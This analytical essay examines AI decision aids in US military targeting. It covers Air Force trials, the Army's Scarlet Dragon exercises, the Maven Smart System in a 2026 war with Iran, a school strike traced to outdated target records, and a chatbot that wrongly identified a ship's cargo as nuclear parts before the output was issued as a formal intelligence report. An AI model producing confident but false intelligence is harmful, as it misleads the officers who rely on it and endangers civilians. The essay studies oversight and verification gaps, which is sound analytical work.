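The organisers defend such short trials mainly as a way to learn what to build. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron in 2025, wants the Air Force to tell companies exactly what it needs instead of waiting for them to guess. Two weeks with battle managers can teach the Air Force a lot about those needs. In the second trial, the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and the Air Force learned that it had to organise its own data better. One company found that a single change to its algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Finding such problems in a Las Vegas office costs much less than finding them after buying the software for every control centre.

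Keeping the trials unclassified also lets allies and small companies take part. Clearing new software for a classified network can take months, by which time it may be out of date.

This is a strong case for the method. The laboratory studies offer no comparable evidence, because their software stayed fixed while people adapted to it. But the trials are less useful as tests, because developers sat beside the battle managers, revised their programs after each run and then demonstrated them in the same kind of scenario. A program corrected for two weeks by the people evaluating it will probably do less well with a new crew in a different war. The Air Force could keep the quick trials and add a final run with new crews, an unseen scenario and outside judges who don't know which plans came from software.

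The trials also suggested that software can broaden the options a team considers, a benefit that speed figures don't measure. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software can suggest the satellite when nobody in the room would think of it, which is the kind of distributed expertise theorists hope for. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and a battle manager who needs software to suggest such equipment is poorly placed to notice when the suggestion is wrong.

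### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020. They started as a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters, according to the Department of War, and now take place three times a year. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, ruling out those they may not lawfully attack, assigning the rest to firing units and striking them. The corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, which gathers sensor data, flags possible targets and sends strike requests up the chain of command.

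In the first exercise, an algorithm searching commercial satellite images found an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system sent the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports a general's statement that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in 2020 and less than one minute by 2024. Most of the improvement could come from connecting computers that had not been connected before, and a faster handover doesn't improve the choice of target.

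*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps improved the system. Companies revised their software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, sometimes in competition with one another, and their engineers worked alongside the soldiers. When the weather changed and an algorithm became less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. They also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is some of the best field evidence of calibrated trust. The soldiers could see when the system was wrong because they had used it in repeated exercises, whereas the DASH crews had two weeks with theirs.

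### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted result of Scarlet Dragon is that about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the most striking public measure of the system's effect on productivity. CSIS takes the result directly from Probasco, as Army Times did in 2024, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence.

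Probasco writes that the corps showed it could "match the performance" of the 2003 cell, which is widely considered the most efficient in American military history. She doesn't define performance or cite a source for the comparison. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched a development exercise in June 2023 and received data from the Maven system. The team worked under an agreement with the corps, and she considered details of the system's use unsuitable for publication. Outsiders can't tell what was measured, though the comparison may well rest on real measurements. Army Times went further, writing that the 20 soldiers managed "the same workload", which would mean handling as many targets. Probasco's wording could equally refer to the time taken per target.

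It matters whether the corps matched the 2003 cell's number of targets, its speed or its error rate. According to Air Force Magazine (2003), coalition aircraft attacked 156 "time-sensitive" targets, ones that might soon disappear, during the invasion, or roughly five a day over about a month. Twenty people with good software might handle five targets a day in an exercise without much strain. Finding and striking a single target as quickly as the 2003 cell did and making as few mistakes would be separate achievements.

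The two staff counts may also cover different jobs. Probasco puts roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include analysts and others who supported it from elsewhere. The corps had support too, from company engineers at the exercises and from at least 21 firms that had worked on the software. If a fair count for the corps were 200 people, the saving would be tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

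The enemy was also different. The 2003 team had to find mobile Scud missiles, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* describes Iraqi forces parking them between houses on residential streets. An exercise can include decoys and civilians, but its organisers decide how many, and they know afterwards which targets were real. They could therefore publish how often the 20 people chose the wrong target, which is the figure the staffing comparison most lacks.

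Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to approve a clear case, but it leaves little chance to notice that the weather has changed and the algorithm should be switched off.

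## AI in the 2026 war against Iran: faster targeting, the Minab school strike and a false intelligence report

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staffs used the Maven Smart System, which soldiers had helped develop in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, to strike thousands of targets. Its performance is harder to judge in a war than in an exercise, because it may take months for anyone to learn which targets were real, and those who do may have reasons to keep quiet. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials and the people who run the programme. Officials have described two failures in some detail: a missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

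### Maven's place in the staff's work

US Central Command (Centcom), which directs American forces in the Middle East, can use Maven for most of the steps between spotting a possible target and striking it. The software first combines data from many sources. Centcom's version used 179 in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Image-recognition programs search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and analysts review the labels. Maven then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit a chosen target, and an officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

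Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staffs used to devote 97% of their time to collecting data and 3% to analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean that if software did all the collecting, the same staff would have 33 times as much time for analysis. Commanders would decide whether to use that time to think longer about each target or to handle more targets with no more thought about each.

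Palantir, the data company that makes Maven, added Anthropic's language model Claude to the system in late 2024. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may describe the same work, since Claude could have suggested targets by ranking entries already on a list, without creating new ones.

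*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments to the tasks that AI tools can support. According to the paper, it is unclear how closely people oversaw these functions in Iran. In most published descriptions, the software sorts and ranks while a person chooses. The war is therefore mainly evidence about decision aids used by a large staff, and only weak evidence about software that fills a post of its own.

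### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. After the first day they averaged about 324 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. The drop suggests that staffs had prepared much of the first day's list in advance, so the interval between strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

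How much of this tempo the software made possible is unclear. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source or baseline. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and refuelling tankers are within reach. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting became fifty times as fast while strikes increased only tenfold. Either something other than targeting limited the campaign or the figures measure different things.

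Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next. On the busiest day, its language models processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words), about 45 times the previous daily peak. These figures measure how much the system was used, not how it affected targeting. Staff also use the models to summarise reports and build small programs for routine tasks, and the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. The surge in tokens could mean that analysts questioned each target more closely or that they had stopped reading the reports themselves.

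### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that small failures had accumulated.

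The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Some dates for the building's change of use come from Bloomberg and others from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
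| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them |
| Before the war | The site goes into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and comes out as a recommended first-day target |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school |

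In a failure of distributed expertise, the analyst's 2019 note never reached the people who chose the targets, because the system that held it was not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Several people reviewed the building over the years without correcting its entry. In July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) sent the Pentagon a letter asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target.

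Maven could combine well over a hundred sources and still lack the crucial one. Showing so much information on one map may even make officers less likely to suspect that something is missing.

Old imagery was also part of the problem. The New York Times reported that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The walls and playground markings were there by then, so the images may have contained evidence that the building was no longer military. A hurried reviewer could still have missed it, especially if the file already identified the building as a naval facility.

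### Checks that shared the same mistake

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, and officials involved in the investigation said the order for so many strikes compressed the time for finalising targets. Staffs had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the aims of an operation. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes before the attack. They could have used the time saved to verify the targets, but they seem to have used it to meet the demand for more.

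Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a human review of the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which can find changes that people miss. Nobody has established whether anyone did. Without newer images to compare, the reviewers had little reason to doubt the outdated record, which made it a common-cause error.

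Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence by itself, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They could not explain where the expectation came from. Together with Semafor's account, this suggests that staff were relying on Maven to flag problems when it would compare images only after a person had flagged one.

This gap is closer to what Wickens and colleagues call missing advice than to the wrong recommendations that misled people in the weapon-matching experiment. Better training in questioning Maven's output would not have helped the staff much, because there was no output to question. They needed to know which checks Maven did not perform.

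US targeting doctrine includes a further, optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Centcom carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, there were already too few people able to check Maven when it was introduced.

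After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. These teams were one of the more independent checks on targeting, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut a number of them by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection also fell from more than thirty staff to seven, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Representative Crow (2026).

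No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and commanders had chosen to leave the teams out of the planning. If a first look took ten minutes, ten people could have covered 1,000 sites in about 17 hours each, while one person would have needed 167 hours. Investigators don't know whether a review would have exposed the mistake. It would have been more likely to do so than rechecking the target file, because it was meant to establish who lived, worked and studied nearby, and public information showed a school there.

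### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Two months before Bloomberg's investigation, CNN gave a different account of the warnings. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. His sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab, describing the same reporting, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform but does not identify the platform as Maven.

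According to CNN's sources, people overruled a correct warning from a machine, whereas Bloomberg's sources say people waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true of different people, since an officer assembling a list may not see an alert that a commander has already dismissed, or may not use the database that displays it. Better alerts would help prevent another such strike where staff never received a warning, but not where commanders chose to go ahead despite one.

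The alerts may also have been too common to be very useful. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning about the age of the intelligence. A commander who rejected all 600 would have lost most of the list, and the warning would not have distinguished the school from hundreds of real military sites. But thirty analysts could have rechecked all 600 in ten hours if each check took half an hour. These numbers are invented, and the true ones might make the commanders' choice look better or worse.

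Commanders could also have held back the buildings they had not rechecked and struck them a day or two later. But planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard navy threatened shipping in the Gulf. Those are serious reasons to strike an active naval headquarters at once, but weaker reasons to strike a site whose use nobody had confirmed for years.

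### Who answers for the strike

Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in the system, and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It also said that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that military users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

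Palantir's answer is compatible with the investigators' account, because none of the officials claimed that Maven had malfunctioned. But it leaves open whether Maven was well designed, since a tool can work as specified and still give its users a false idea of what it checks. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. These functions may help considerably, but they can compare only the records they can access, so they would have found the 2019 note only if someone had first connected the system that held it.

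In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. RUSI's researchers also blame a lack of diligence in keeping intelligence up to date, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian protection, and insist that commanders, analysts and technicians must be held accountable. The later accounts don't contradict this judgement about responsibility, but they make it less useful as an explanation, because people's expectations of the software contributed to the error.

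In September, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day in the town of Lamerd amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report isn't binding, but it could support a later case in an international court.

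The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Another official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The mission's finding concerned a failure to verify and did not depend on intent to hit a school, so the official's statement does not answer it.

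The Pentagon has not published its own review of the strike. An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April, and by September officials said the investigation was nearly complete. In October, Hegseth's advisers told colleagues they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian outlet 72news.ru's summary of reporting in The Atlantic, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), still listed the cause of the strike among the things the Pentagon had not disclosed.

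Secrecy also affected the forces still fighting. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. They also said that nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth assessment of the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that assessment, and that the failures went back years and needed longer study. An outside investigator is a reasonable choice for assigning blame, but to help prevent another mistake, a short warning about old database entries could have gone to every targeting staff in the first week, when the initial reviews had already pointed to outdated intelligence.

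### A false report in an official format

The Minab strike began with a wrong record that both people and software accepted, whereas a chatbot seems to have introduced the error in the case of the Chinese ship. CNN revealed the ship incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described a report that had circulated across the US military that spring.

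According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

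The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war, though a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports.

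Reformatting the report probably did as much harm as the original mistake. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because they assume an analyst has weighed the evidence. Once a program can produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds, the format no longer shows that anyone did that work. Here it made a chatbot's guess look like a finished assessment, much as a typed "F-14" label on the Vincennes made one operator's mistake look as reliable as the radar's measurements.

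This error should have been easier to catch than the one at Minab. The people who received the report did not share the chatbot's mistake, and the manifest was available to check. Anyone who understood it might have found the discrepancy by comparing it with the conclusion at any point before the aircraft took off. There was probably time to do this, since cargo ships take days to cross an ocean. The interception was not as urgent as defending against a missile, and the check more likely came late out of habit than for lack of time.

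A person stopped the operation, which supports the case for keeping people involved. But the published accounts don't explain why officials took a second look. If a rule required one before any boarding, a final safeguard worked, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the same report might have been believed on another day.

### Benefits without error rates

Commanders value AI for its speed despite these failures. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. Klare reports that US officials credit Maven with letting American forces disable Iranian capabilities before Iran could rebuild them. Stanley says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with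 possible targets already marked.

Fresh images in minutes are a real gain, and could prevent mistakes like the one at Minab if staffs use them to recheck old targets as well as to find new ones. The broader claims are harder to assess. 72news.ru reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged 23 service members killed and more than 850 wounded. A slower campaign might have given Iran more time to hit back and led to more American deaths, or the number might have been about the same, but there is no slower campaign to compare with. Stanley also said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, so faster targeting may have moved the bottleneck to the supply of weapons.

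The most important missing number is the share of targets that were wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The data predate the war, and CSIS considers the system much improved since. The data also measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the school was already on file under the wrong description, so even a perfect image detector might have confirmed only that there was a building at the listed coordinates.

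Faster targeting can lead to more mistakes even if the error rate falls. Suppose a slower staff struck 100 targets a day and got 1% of them wrong, which is one mistake a day. A faster staff that struck 1,000 a day and got only 0.5% wrong would make five. Defenders of the software could truthfully cite the halved error rate, and critics the fivefold increase in wrongful strikes. Which comparison matters more depends on whether the extra 900 strikes were worth making, which data about the software can't show.

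A count of known tragedies does not give an error rate, because journalists are more likely to hear about a strike on a school full of children than about one on an empty warehouse that the military mistook for an arsenal. Some civilian deaths also have causes other than choosing the wrong target. At Kuhestak on 1 September, an explosion at a wedding killed five people. The lawmakers' letter cites a Washington Post report that one of six American weapons aimed at a nearby communications complex had missed. If so, the weapon failed or the decision to strike so close to a home was wrong, and better target identification would not have prevented the deaths.

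The Pentagon could measure the error rate without revealing its methods. It could draw 500 of the 13,000 targets at random and have analysts who took no part in the campaign check each one against imagery from the week it was struck. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.6%, which would still allow for as many as 78 wrong targets among the 13,000. A larger sample would narrow the range. The analysts could also check whether targets that carried a warning about old intelligence were wrong more often than those that did not.

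It is harder to estimate what Maven itself contributed, because there is nothing similar enough to compare the campaign with. Earlier wars had different enemies, weapons and rules, and staffs in this war may have used manual methods only for unusual targets. Investigators could give the same old target files to staffs working with and without the software, allowing some in each group a day and others an hour. This could separate the effect of Maven from that of haste, which is not possible from the reporting on Minab.

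### The pressure to adopt AI faster

The war began about seven weeks after the Pentagon made rapid adoption of AI its official policy. In January 2026, Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every level of classification. He promised to encourage experiments and remove bureaucratic barriers. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes an accompanying instruction for the department to become "AI-first". The strategy also gave commanders a financial reason to comply because, according to RUSI, exercises that don't incorporate AI face a review by the officials who oversee programme costs. Bainbridge's advice that operators regularly practise by hand would be awkward to follow under such a rule, unless exercises included some runs with the software and some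 without it.

On 9 March, soon after the strike on the school, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, which would give it a regular place in the budget. The 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. Feinberg wanted decision-making with AI to be the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and forces across the services. According to CSIS, a 2025 government audit found that this plan lacked a guiding framework and that the services knew too little about one another's experiments.

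Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main suppliers, had meanwhile refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made agreements with its competitors. The restrictions would not have prevented the Minab strike or the false intelligence report, because people approved the strike, and a person wrote to the chatbot and sent out its answer.

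A presidential memorandum in June ordered an update to the autonomous-weapons policy by September. Even a strict update might not have covered the targeting lists, because an officer using Maven still chooses the targets, and it would not have applied to an analyst using a chatbot.

Defenders of the faster pace argue that delay is also dangerous. The Pentagon fears falling behind China, and Stanley told a conference in September that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action". He also says he worries about mistakes and wants people and machines to check one another, because each makes errors alone. Under the old methods, a school remained in a database as a military site for years, and civilians were killed in Kabul without Maven being involved. Some targeting experts propose connecting the databases and automatically comparing every target with current maps, which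 would be a sensible use of software.

Critics reply that the Pentagon has sped up target selection while cutting the staff who check the targets. Just Security, an online law and security forum, points to a cut of about 10% in the department's workforce over the previous year, in addition to the losses in civilian protection. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, told an interviewer that approving targets could become a formality if people simply accept what the machine gives them. This criticism is compatible with Stanley's aim, because a team in which people and machines check one another still needs enough people, with enough time and a source of information the machine doesn't share.

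Intelligence experts quoted by CNN identified a more basic gap, the lack of a common standard for verifying what AI tools produce. Different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A common standard could start with a simple rule that every intelligence report must identify the conclusions an AI model reached and name the person who checked them against the sources. The analyst in the Chinese ship case would have needed to add only a line or two to comply.
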